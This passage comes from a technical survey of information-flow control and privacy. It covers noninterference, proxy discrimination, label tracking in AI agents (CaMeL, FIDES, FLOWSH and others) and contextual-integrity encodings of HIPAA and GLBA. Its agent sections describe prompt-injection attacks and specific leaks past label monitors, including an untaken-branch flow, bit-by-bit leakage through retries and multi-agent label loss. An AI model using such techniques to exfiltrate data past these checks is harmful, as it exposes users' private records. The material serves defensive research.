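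Randomness also complicates the definition. Models usually pick each piece of text at random from weighted options, so the same file can get "flag" on one run and "no flag" on the next. The pair formula then fails even if religion plays no part. A relaxed version, generalized noninterference, requires only that whatever the observer sees would have been possible with any restricted input. This is too weak for the border agency, because a model that flags 90% of people of one religion and 10% of the other would pass, since both answers are possible for everyone.

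Clarkson and Schneider show how fragile such a rule is with an example. A program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program complies. But if the three options are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three. A later version that keeps only the third option outputs the secret every time. Removing some of a system's behaviours can break a hyperproperty such as this one, though it can never break a trace property.

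A better rule for the agency compares probabilities:

for every file x: Pr(flag | x, religion A) = Pr(flag | x, religion B).

Nobody knows how to prove noninterference for a large model that has the religion field in its context. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use software tools, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it. Running two copies of the system doesn't help without an adequate model of both runs. The code of an agent's tools doesn't necessarily show which inputs the agent will send them.

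Testing can show that a model violates the rule. An auditor could submit one file 1,000 times with religion A and 1,000 times with religion B. If the model flags the first version 120 times and the second 60 times, the auditor can reject independence, because equal probabilities would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 such tests. If the model flags each version 90 times, the true rates could still differ by two percentage points. That result would also apply only to that file, and a form with 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled out in more than a billion ways.

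The simplest guarantee is to withhold the data. If neither the context nor any tool available to the model contains a traveller's religion, two files that differ only in religion are identical when they reach the model, so the model assigns them identical probabilities. As with the phone-location rule, the engineer only has to verify ordinary software, in this case the code that assembles the context and controls the tools. That code must also handle free text, since an officer's note might mention that the traveller was going to a mosque.

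### Stand-ins

A model that never receives a traveller's religion can still act on it. Suppose 1,000 travellers come from two postcodes. North has 450 people of religion A and 50 of religion B, while South has 50 of religion A and 450 of religion B. A program that flags everyone from North flags 90% of the travellers of religion A and 10% of those of religion B. But changing a traveller's religion without changing the postcode never changes the flag, so the program satisfies noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that their approach did not address the inference of unauthorized information from authorized information.

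Banning all data from which someone could infer religion would be too strict. If a file has enough fields, almost any attribute can be predicted from them together, so the ban would rule out most machine-learned models. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, proposed a narrower test that looks at the steps inside a program. A program uses a proxy for a protected attribute if the result of some step is strongly associated with that attribute and changing the result can change the program's output. The second condition is interference again, applied to an intermediate step instead of an input.

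Both conditions come in degrees. Let X be the result of the step, Z the protected attribute and H the amount of uncertainty in bits. The strength of the association is

1 − ( H(X given Z) + H(Z given X) ) / H(X and Z together),

which runs from 0 for independence to 1 when each determines the other. The influence of the step is the chance that the output changes if the result for a randomly chosen person replaces the real one. In the postcode program, the association is 1 − 0.94/1.47, or about 0.36, and the influence is 0.5.

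Inspecting a program reveals uses of information that comparing its outcomes would miss. Datta and colleagues start with the example of Target, a retailer criticized in 2012 for inferring from purchases which customers were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. A retailer could disguise this by also sending the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and who ignore advertising. Receiving an advertisement would then not be associated with pregnancy, but the code would still contain the step that infers it.

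They also proved that input-output behaviour alone can't settle the matter, because four reasonable demands on a definition conflict:

- Using the attribute directly counts as use.
- Computing the attribute perfectly from other data, and using the result instead, still counts.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- A program whose inputs are independent of the attribute does not use it.

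The conflict appears in an example with two independent coin tosses, Z and X, and a variable Y that records whether they differ. A program that reports whether Z and X differ uses Z directly. If it instead computes Z from X and Y, X cancels out and the program outputs Y. The first three demands imply that this program uses Z, but Y is independent of Z, so the fourth implies that it does not. Datta and colleagues therefore let the verdict depend on how the program is written, so two programs with identical behaviour can get different verdicts.

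In one experiment, they trained a decision tree, a model made of nested yes-or-no questions, on about 48,000 census records to predict income. They left out marital status, but the tree relied on a "relationship" field that was nearly a copy of it. When they removed that field and retrained, the predictions had little association with marital status overall, but one part of the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into another stand-in. Their repair program replaced such stand-ins with constants.

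Once a stand-in is found, someone must still judge whether using it is wrong. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, a program breaks the ban only if it contains a stand-in that a "normative judgment oracle" rejects. In practice, the oracle is a person or a compliance team. In a model for advertising contraceptives, trained on an Indonesian survey, low education stood in for religion, which Datta and colleagues called potentially concerning. In a model that predicted which students' grades would suffer, short study time stood in for drinking. They considered this acceptable because study time clearly matters for grades. "Acceptable" is thus a human-judged term, as are the thresholds for association and influence, but the software shows the judge exactly which step to consider.

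The method needs the program's code, data on the protected attribute and an operator who is not trying to evade the check. It can miss many weak stand-ins that are powerful together. It also does not extend to language models, because a deep neural network written in the form it requires would be a prohibitively large program. The border agency could withhold more fields, such as religion, postcode, name and meal choice, and prove noninterference for each. The model might still use a combination of the remaining fields as a stand-in for a withheld one, as the retrained income tree did.

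## Tracking restricted data through programs and AI agents

Proving noninterference by comparing runs takes a lot of work for each new program. Labeling the restricted data and tracking the labels often takes less work. A label records who may receive the data or how it may be used, and a checker carries the label along as the program copies, combines and tests the data. When data is about to leave the system, the checker only has to compare its label with the destination's.

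### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out the standard rules for labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Labels have an order, written ⊑ and read "may flow to". With two labels, public ⊑ restricted, so public data may go into a restricted file, but restricted data may not go into a public one. Any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that both may flow to. Data made from two sources gets the join of their labels, so a report that draws on public and restricted records is restricted.

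A label can also be a list of permitted readers. Data may then flow to a list that leaves some readers out, but never to one that adds any, and the join of two lists is their overlap. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example in which A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Only B and C may read a text that combines the two documents, because A may not read the second and D may not read the first.

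### Checking a program before it runs

Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, turned these rules into a type system, meaning a set of checks on a program's text before anyone runs it. The programmer gives each variable a label, and an expression gets the join of the labels of its variables. The simplest leak is a direct copy:

public := secret

The checker rejects this line because a restricted label may not flow to a public one. But a program can also leak without copying anything:

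if secret then public := 1 else public := 0

Neither assignment mentions the secret, yet anyone who sees the public variable afterwards knows whether the secret was true. To catch this, the checker keeps a context label k, the join of the labels of all the conditions that surround the current line. In a notation slightly different from the original, the rules are:

- Assignment: x := e passes in context k if label(e) ⊔ k ⊑ label(x).
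- Branching: "if e then c₁ else c₂" passes in context k if c₁ and c₂ both pass in context k ⊔ label(e).

In the example, the condition is restricted, so both assignments are in a restricted context. The number 1 is public, but its join with the context is restricted, so assigning it to a public variable fails. Loops follow the same rule as branches.

Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved that every program that passes satisfies the two-run form of noninterference if both runs finish. The proof relies on two facts. First, an expression reads only variables whose labels may flow to its own label, so a public expression never reads a secret. Second, a command that passes in context k writes only to variables labeled k or above, so commands inside a branch on a secret never change public variables.

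The theorem covers only the final values of simple programs that do one thing at a time, without random choices. A secret may still affect how long the program takes or whether it finishes. The programmer must also label the inputs correctly, because the proof doesn't check the labels.

### Why no checker gets every program right

The rules also reject this program:

if secret then public := 1 else public := 1

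This program leaks nothing, because the public variable ends up as 1 either way. The type system, which is sound but not complete, still rejects it, because its rules depend only on where an assignment appears and which labels are involved, and those are the same as in the leaking program.

A cleverer checker could notice that the two branches are identical. However, no checker can get every program right. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide such a property for all programs. For noninterference, the reason is easy to see. Take any program P that doesn't touch the two variables, and add a line at the end:

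P; public := secret

The combined program leaks the secret if P finishes, but not if P runs forever, because then the last line never executes. A checker that was both sound and complete could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem is about checking all programs, so it doesn't rule out perfect checks for limited classes of programs. The border agency's screening program had only four possible runs, so a checker can try them all. No perfect check exists for general-purpose languages, so designers who want a guarantee against leaks give up completeness.

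### Following labels through an agent

An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so there is usually no complete program to check beforehand. Its developers can instead track labels while it runs. They treat the model as an opaque step, so its output gets the join of the labels on all its inputs. Before each tool call runs, a monitor checks the call's labels against a policy.

Suppose an agent has read both documents in the readers example. Everything it writes now has the label {B, C}. The monitor allows an email to B but blocks any email to A, even one that only suggests lunch.

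Most of this research aims to stop prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. Labels therefore also record whether data came from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows consequential actions, such as payments, only if everything that influenced the request was trusted. The same kind of labels and checks could enforce a rule that phone locations may be sent only to a rescue team.

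### CaMeL

A simple version of this scheme makes an agent nearly useless, because after reading one untrusted email it can no longer take any action that requires trust. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which avoids this by using two models. The first receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a Python program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted data, for instance to summarize an email, but cannot use tools. An email can affect which of the program's branches runs, but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks labels as the program runs and checks them against a policy at every tool call.

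The checks reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks and attacks for agents, with three runs per task. Using the model GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. The checks stopped every attack in the runs that finished. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL, run on the whole benchmark, completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded. Both sets of figures come from developers of competing systems, and CaMeL's own developers might have configured it better.

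CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. One involves a branch that the program doesn't take. Suppose that an attacker wants to know whether an account balance is above some threshold, and gets the agent to run these four steps:

| Step | If the balance is above | If the balance is not above |
|---|---|---|
| tmp := true; rich := true | both public | both public |
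| if balance > threshold then tmp := false | tmp is false, restricted | skipped: tmp is true, public |
| if tmp then rich := false | skipped: rich is true, public | rich is false, public |
| if rich then email the attacker | email sent | no email |

In both columns, "rich" reveals the answer but still has a public label. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, and in the left-hand column the step that would raise the label of "rich" never runs. The 1996 type system would reject this program because it checks both branches in advance. The other leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks that information between attempts. An attacker who can trigger enough retries could extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

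### FIDES and a machine-checked alternative

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the deciding model read a tool's result only if this would not raise the label of the model's context. It stores any other result in a variable, which the model can pass to another tool without seeing the contents. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a second, isolated model and limit the answer to, say, yes or no.

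On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, the agents completed these percentages of tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

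Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. FIDES thus recovers part of the performance lost to the checks, except on the travel tasks, where the checks block little and the model often mishandled the variables. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score with checks from 41% to 68%. Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES as an experimental feature to its toolkit for building agents.

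Costa and colleagues proved that this kind of tracking guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that for any fixed sequence of steps, the publicly visible results don't depend on restricted data. This rules out direct leaks such as "public := secret". But restricted data may still affect which sequence the agent follows, as when a program branches on a secret, so someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may learn something. They considered noninterference too strict for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent might have read something restricted.

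Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for agents. They designed a small programming language in which every value has a label, and used the proof checker Lean to verify the theorem for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. The theorem allows for random outputs but, like the 1996 theorem, does not cover information leaked by whether a run finishes. It also does not cover what happens inside the model. Anything the model writes after reading a secret counts as secret, however harmless, and the guarantee applies only to data that still has a public label.

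Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and tracking always on, about as many as CaMeL completed without checks. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, which the attacker had replaced. The agent's program had relabelled the file's contents as trusted, which the language permits as an explicit exception. Without this exception, the agent would have blocked the attack, but it couldn't have paid a genuine bill either.

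### FLOWSH

These systems work best with tools whose effects are known beforehand, such as a tool that sends email. Many agents also use a shell, the text interface through which programmers give a computer commands, and a single shell command can start other programs that read and change many files. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that records every file a command opens and every site it contacts, then combines their labels into one label for the whole command. It holds back changes to files until the command ends and applies them only if the policy allows, much like the monitors that hold actions until a series complies. Network requests can't be undone, so the shell checks each one before sending it. Labels stay attached to files across sessions.

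When FLOWSH would block something, it can ask a person instead. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive setup that has no tracking and so asks about every action it can't guarantee to be safe, or, when nobody is there to ask, allows everything. They used 17 office-type tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for shell work, and ran each three times:

| Tasks | Approver | Permissive setup | FLOWSH |
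|---|---|---|---|
| Office | yes | 96% completed, 6.7 requests per completed task | 88% completed, 1.2 requests |
| Office | no | 94% completed | 59% completed |
| Terminal-Bench | yes | 78% completed, 9.7 requests | 68% completed, 0.4 requests |
| Terminal-Bench | no | 78% completed | 62% completed |

In the attack tests, the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote once the attacker's text reached it. With no approver, all 51 attacks that reached the model succeeded in the permissive setup, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. Kim and colleagues do not back these test results with a theorem like the one for the LLMbda language.

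The approver in these tests was also ideal, denying every request that an attack had influenced and granting all others. Real people do worse. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Fewer requests should help, but the researchers haven't tested whether people make better decisions when they get fewer.

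### Labels with probabilities

So far, this section has treated every file as either restricted or unrestricted. In practice, an office may rely on a classifier that gives only a fairly high probability that a file contains personal data, or on redaction software that sometimes misses a name. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability.

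In their example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b and sends it to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But they may not be independent. File a may contain the kind of data that the software misses, in which case the risk from file a is 0.1 instead of 0.09. If, in addition, file b is sensitive only when file a causes no leak, the two risks add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. An office that blocks transfers at a risk of 0.3 or more would allow this one if it assumed independence, but block it if it assumed the worst case.

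Calculating the exact worst case takes too long for most runs, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that they proved never falls below the true worst case. The proof assumes that the starting probabilities are correct and that an attacker can't change them, for example by writing text that reliably fools the classifier.

They tested the system on recorded agent runs, comparing its approximate decisions with those from the exact calculation at several risk limits. The approximation blocked every action that the exact calculation would block, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. These results show that the approximation is close, but not how often real files would leak, because they generated the starting probabilities for the runs at random. They also did not measure how many tasks an agent completes under this system.

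### Labels that spread

Joins can only add restrictions, so each document an agent reads can shorten the list of permitted readers. After a day's work on many case files, the list may contain only the analyst. FLOWSH makes this worse by counting a file as read even if a command only opens it, and by giving all of a command's outputs the same label. In the probabilistic system, the worst-case risk can similarly approach 100% on long runs that merge many files, even if each file is probably harmless.

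Without an approver, FLOWSH completed all 24 office runs whose data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data. An agent that looks up people in confidential records while reading web pages and incoming mail would usually be doing work of the second kind.

The remedies all let some information out by exception, as declassification does. A person can approve a transfer, or a policy can accept yes-or-no answers from the isolated model. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but an agent can ask many questions. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and has the model rewrite it from those alone, so the answer gets only their labels.

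Labels can also spread too little for some bans. The join of two public labels is public, even if the two labeled records together reveal something sensitive.

### Labels that start out wrong

Every guarantee in this section depends on the labels data has when it enters the system. In the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This tests the tracking without interference from labeling mistakes, but an office can't label data this way because it has no list of the attacks it will face. FLOWSH gives all data from one website the same label, although a site such as GitHub hosts material from millions of people. In its tests, FLOWSH also treated software repositories as trusted, so a malicious package from one would have entered with a trusted label.

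Data can also lose its labels when it passes from one system to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent included a summary of the details in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the attacker's address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so the data kept its labels.

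The analyst who buys phone locations from a broker and uploads them as a file creates the same problem for a surveillance ban. The office's own phone-location table may have a strict label, but the purchased file has none. If the default label is public, the agent can send the locations to anyone without breaking the policy. FLOWSH's suggested default for files, "untrusted, readable only by the user", would prevent that. It would also restrict every harmless unlabelled file and anything the agent made from those files.

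## Contextual integrity and rules on passing information

A label can list who may receive a record, but people expect more than that when they share information. A family doctor may tell a heart specialist about a patient's condition, but if the specialist told the patient's employer the same fact, most people would call it a breach of privacy. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains such cases with her theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of its social setting. Computer scientists have expressed part of the theory in logic and used it to encode two US privacy laws.

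### Five parameters

Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, describes a flow by its actors, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. The actors are the sender, the recipient and the subject, so there are five parameters in all. The two medical flows look like this:

| Parameter | First flow | Second flow |
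|---|---|---|
| Sender | family doctor | specialist |
| Recipient | specialist | employer |
| Subject | patient | patient |
| Type of information | heart diagnosis | heart diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | in confidence | without the patient's consent |

Healthcare norms allow the first flow and forbid the second. If the patient had asked the specialist to write to the employer, only the last entry would change, and the second flow could be acceptable.

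Nissenbaum argues that no parameter can replace the others. A rule about "sensitive" information would treat the two flows alike, because both carry the same diagnosis. A right to control information about oneself covers only transmission principles based on consent. A witness under oath has to answer whether or not anyone consents, and friends expect to hear about each other's problems, while patients don't expect to hear about their doctors' problems.

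The theory also covers facts that anyone could already see. In the road toll example in *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum 2007), a collector who took cash saw each car but didn't know the driver and soon forgot the details. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a central database, which keeps a permanent record that many people can consult. The recipients, the information and the terms have all changed, even though the car is no more visible than before.

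The purchased phone locations that the office's ban failed to cover are a similar case. Nissenbaum lists "bought" among the transmission principles, so a norm can distinguish data that the office bought from data it obtained under a warrant. The rule "the office receives phone locations only under a warrant" forbids the purchase. To check compliance, an auditor needs a log of how the office obtained each file.

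### Norms in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses such norms in temporal logic. In its model, a trace records the messages that people in various roles send each other. The formula send(p₁, p₂, m) means that p₁ sends message m to p₂, and contains(m, q, t) means that m contains information of type t about person q.

A positive norm permits a flow if some condition holds. A negative norm permits a flow only if some condition holds. To comply, a flow must satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. With φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones, the rule is

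for all p₁, p₂, q, m, t: □ ( send(p₁, p₂, m) and contains(m, q, t) → (φ₁⁺ or φ₂⁺ or …) and (φ₁⁻ and φ₂⁻ and …) ).

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, contains norms of both kinds. One positive norm lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. One negative norm allows the disclosure of psychotherapy notes only if the patient has authorized it, with a few exceptions. If these were the only two norms, a doctor could send blood test results to a specialist for treatment, because the positive norm permits it and the negative one doesn't apply. Sending psychotherapy notes to the same specialist without authorization would violate the negative norm. The doctor also couldn't send the blood test results to an employer, because no positive norm permits it, even though neither norm mentions employers.

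Conditions can concern the past, as the authorization does, or the future. Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, gives the example of a rule that banks must notify customers when they share their data with unaffiliated companies, either before or after sharing it. With ◇ for "at this point or a later one", the rule is

□ ( share → ( ◆ notice or ◇ notice ) ).

Like the rule on deleting phone locations, this one needs a deadline before any finite log can break it.

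Future duties also make it harder to decide whether a bank may share a file now. Barth and colleagues say that an act weakly complies if it breaks no condition that applies at present, and strongly complies if the bank can also still meet all the resulting duties. Suppose a bank shares a customer's file and plans to send the notice later, but another rule forbids it to contact this customer again. Sharing the file breaks no present condition, but it complies only weakly because the bank cannot send the notice without breaking the other rule.

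A monitor that tests only for weak compliance can therefore let a bank reach a position where it cannot avoid a violation. Testing for strong compliance requires searching the possible futures, which standard procedures for temporal logic can do for the rules in Barth and colleagues' model. A bank that passes this test can still send the notice, but it may forget to.

### One clause of the financial privacy law

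The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) of 1999 restricts what US financial institutions may disclose about consumers. Under one clause, a bank may not give nonpublic personal information to an unaffiliated company unless the consumer first had an opportunity to object. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, wrote this clause as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

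for all p₁, p₂, q, m, t: □ ( send(p₁, p₂, m) and contains(m, q, t) and bank(p₁) and not affiliate(p₂, p₁) and consumer(q, p₁) and nonpublic(t) → ( ¬optout(q, p₁, p₂, t) S≥c notice(p₁, q, p₂, t) ) ).

The part before the last arrow identifies the flows the clause covers, using four of Nissenbaum's parameters: sender, recipient, subject and type. The part after it is the transmission principle, which requires that the bank notified the consumer at least c days ago and that the consumer has not opted out since. The rule on revoked attack approvals has the same form, with the authorization in place of the notice and the revocation in place of the opt-out.

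The clause gives no value for c. DeYoung and colleagues inferred that some time must pass, because a consumer who gets the notice a minute before the disclosure has no real opportunity to object. Congress left the details to regulators, and four agencies published joint rules in the Federal Register's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information* (2000). With c set at 30 days, the formula gives these verdicts on one customer's log:

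| Date | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | bank sends notice | |
| 20 March | bank sends data to a marketing company | violation: only 19 days since the notice |
| 5 April | bank sends data again | permitted |
| 10 April | customer opts out | |
| 15 April | bank sends data again | violation: customer has opted out |
| 20 April | bank sends a new notice | |
| 25 May | bank sends data again | permitted |

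The last verdict is surprising because, under the formula, a bank can cancel an opt-out by sending a new notice and waiting 30 days. The customer would probably call this a violation. A drafter who wants opt-outs to last would instead require that the customer has never opted out, or has since withdrawn the opt-out. Both formulas are exact, and two people encoding the same clause could choose different ones.

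Encoding a law can also reveal gaps in it. Under another GLBA clause, an outside company that receives data from a bank may pass it to a second outsider only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there itself. But the clause covers only companies that got the data directly from a financial institution. If a bank sends data to a marketing company, which passes it to a broker, which sells it to a government office, the clause restricts the marketing company but not the broker. DeYoung and colleagues consider this a loophole and propose covering all data that originated at a bank. Their logic can express this broader rule by tracing the data back through any number of transfers.

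This clause defines lawful transfers in terms of other lawful transfers, so more than one set of transfers can fit the definition. DeYoung and colleagues chose the largest such set so that the formula would forbid only what the law forbids.

### Encoding whole statutes

Barth and colleagues had encoded only sample clauses. DeYoung and colleagues encoded every requirement in the two laws that concerns sending information, which took about 120 pages including the legal text and explanations. They left out sections that make only general demands, such as GLBA's instruction to develop standards for keeping customer records secure. They then estimated how much human work it would take to check each clause:

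| | HIPAA | GLBA |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses encoded | 84 | 15 |
| Positive norms | 58 | 0 |
| Negative norms | 7 | 5 |
| Exceptions | 19 | 10 |
| No audit work per disclosure | 17 | 8 |
| A little work by a trained non-expert | 30 | 4 |
| Substantial work by a medical or legal expert | 37 | 3 |

HIPAA and GLBA have different mixes of norms because their defaults are opposite. HIPAA forbids any disclosure that it doesn't list as permitted, while GLBA permits any disclosure that it doesn't forbid. OpenAI's published contract language is closer to GLBA, since it allows "all lawful purposes" and then lists restrictions. Language like this permits any lawful use that nobody thought of.

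People have to do so much of the checking because the formulas depend on facts that a program can't look up. All but one of the clauses depend on what kind of information a message contains, which is hard to determine from free text. Nearly all the HIPAA clauses and half the GLBA clauses also depend on someone's purpose or belief. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that the death resulted from a crime. DeYoung and colleagues represented this suspicion with a symbol in the formula and left it for a person to judge.

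The clauses that need no work for each disclosure still require preparation. A bank's lawyers can approve one privacy notice so that every copy counts as valid. A hospital can give its information desk access only to the patient directory, so that the desk can't disclose anything else. Without these steps, an organization would have more to check by hand.

### Auditing an incomplete log

Hospitals often can't wait for a person to decide whether the unsettled conditions hold. A doctor in an emergency, for example, needs a patient's record at once. DeYoung and colleagues therefore recommend allowing access when the conditions might hold and auditing it later. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) gives an algorithm for the audit. The algorithm treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown, settles whatever parts of the policy it can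 from the known facts, and returns a shorter policy containing only the open questions.

One of their examples is a simplified hospital policy. The hospital may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented. Suppose that the hospital sends Ann's blood test to three recipients and that the log records every consent:

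| Recipient | Known from the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee, marked "follow-up study" | Dr Lee is Ann's doctor; no consent | open: is a follow-up study treatment? |
| Ann's employer | not her doctor; Ann consented | complies |
| an insurer | not her doctor; no consent | violation |

The auditor has to decide only whether a follow-up study counts as treatment. If it does, the first message complies, and otherwise the message is a violation. When more information arrives, the auditor can run the algorithm again on the shorter policy.

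Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes and leaves open only facts that can't be determined from the log. They also proved that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the shorter policy. The algorithm is therefore sound and complete, provided the log and the people's answers are correct. In the example, senders mark each message with the types of information it carries, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that these marks may be wrong.

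They estimated that the algorithm could settle every fact in 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses, and at least 80% of the facts in another 24. The other 43 clauses depend more heavily on people. These figures count facts in formulas, not how often a hospital would need a person to decide. If most of a hospital's disclosures fell under a few treatment clauses, how often it needed a person would depend almost entirely on those clauses. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports that the algorithm ran fast enough for practical use in tests on simulated logs. The human decisions are likely to take much longer than the computation.

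For policies without human-judged terms or future duties, the same algorithm can act as a monitor by running at every event. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) states that earlier monitors used less time and memory than audits but could handle fewer policies.

Datta's talk also describes a later checker that Microsoft used on the data systems of its Bing search engine. To apply a policy, the checker needed to know what kind of data each program handled. About 200 annotations were enough to label 60% of the programs and datasets, because labels spread along the data flows. But Datta noted that the policies in use were "quite far" from the norms of contextual integrity. One policy, for example, restricted the use of internet addresses for advertising, regardless of who had sent or received them.

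### The missing test of legitimacy

All these encodings start from norms that someone has already chosen. Datta says they cover the "descriptive component" of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum's theory also has a test of whether a norm deserves to be followed. When a new practice conflicts with an established norm, she compares how each affects the interests of the people involved, how each fares by general values such as fairness and civil liberties, and how well each serves the purposes of its setting. She says the last comparison sets her theory apart from many others.

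Her main reason for the test is that privacy norms often protect more than the person the information is about. Someone with a stigmatized infectious disease may avoid doctors who don't keep secrets, and then infect other people. Secret ballots protect voters from intimidation and give rich and poor an equal say. Members of a parliament can also face threats, but they vote openly so that voters can hold them to account. A list of norms could include both voting rules, but the rules differ because the two kinds of vote serve different purposes.

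Without such a test, the theory would also justify whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum accepts that it has a conservative side, but she treats a broken norm as a warning to investigate, and some changes turn out to be improvements. The test also guards against companies defining the context by their own business models, as some had proposed to the US government. They could then write norms that permit anything they wanted to do, and a checker would correctly report that they complied.

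Computer scientists reply that a checker needs only the norms. In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues separate the question of which policies are appropriate from that of how to represent and enforce them, and work on the second. This is a good reply for an existing contract, because an auditor can determine whether the Department of War kept to a clause without a theory of what intelligence agencies are for.

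The reply is weaker when no norm covers a flow. Nissenbaum points out that explicit norms cover only a fraction of the flows in daily life and that technology creates flows nobody had imagined. An AI agent that merges purchased records of someone's movements and web browsing may create one. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* considers the related problem of data, such as bare coordinates, that reveals little until someone draws inferences from it. When no norm covers a flow, a checker can only apply its default. HIPAA's default blocks the flow even if it is harmless, and GLBA's permits the flow even if it defeats the purpose of the ban. A person has to judge the new flow and write a norm for it before the checker can do better.

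Some researchers have tried to make that judgement more systematic. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz proposed modelling a setting's goal with Markov decision processes, which represent how an agent can choose actions step by step to reach a goal. In a progress report in the same work, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) described some success in deriving legitimate norms from a setting's purpose, but said more work was needed on how purposes themselves are determined.

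Another approach is to derive the rules from surveys. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, surveyed more than 450 people about information flows in education, such as a professor sharing a student's grades. They turned the majority views into rules that a program could check for contradictions and apply to each flow. The expectations collected in a survey are the starting point for Nissenbaum's test. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, found that studies of people's privacy attitudes often stop there and rarely use the full theory to evaluate a flow.

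### Language models as judges

A language model could answer some of the questions that the HIPAA and GLBA encodings left to people, such as whether an email contains health information. It could also judge directly whether a flow is appropriate. But an audit that relied on a model's answers would inherit its mistakes, even though the audit algorithm has been proved correct. If the model overlooked a diagnosis in an email, the algorithm would never apply the rules on diagnoses to that email.

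*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* tests whether AI systems follow norms when several actors handle a user's private data. The researchers generate scenarios from the categories of contextual integrity theory and simulate the actors under social and contextual pressure. They vary the model, the decision logic and what they call the cognitive profile. A system earns credit both for withholding information when the norms forbid sharing it and for sharing information when they permit it.

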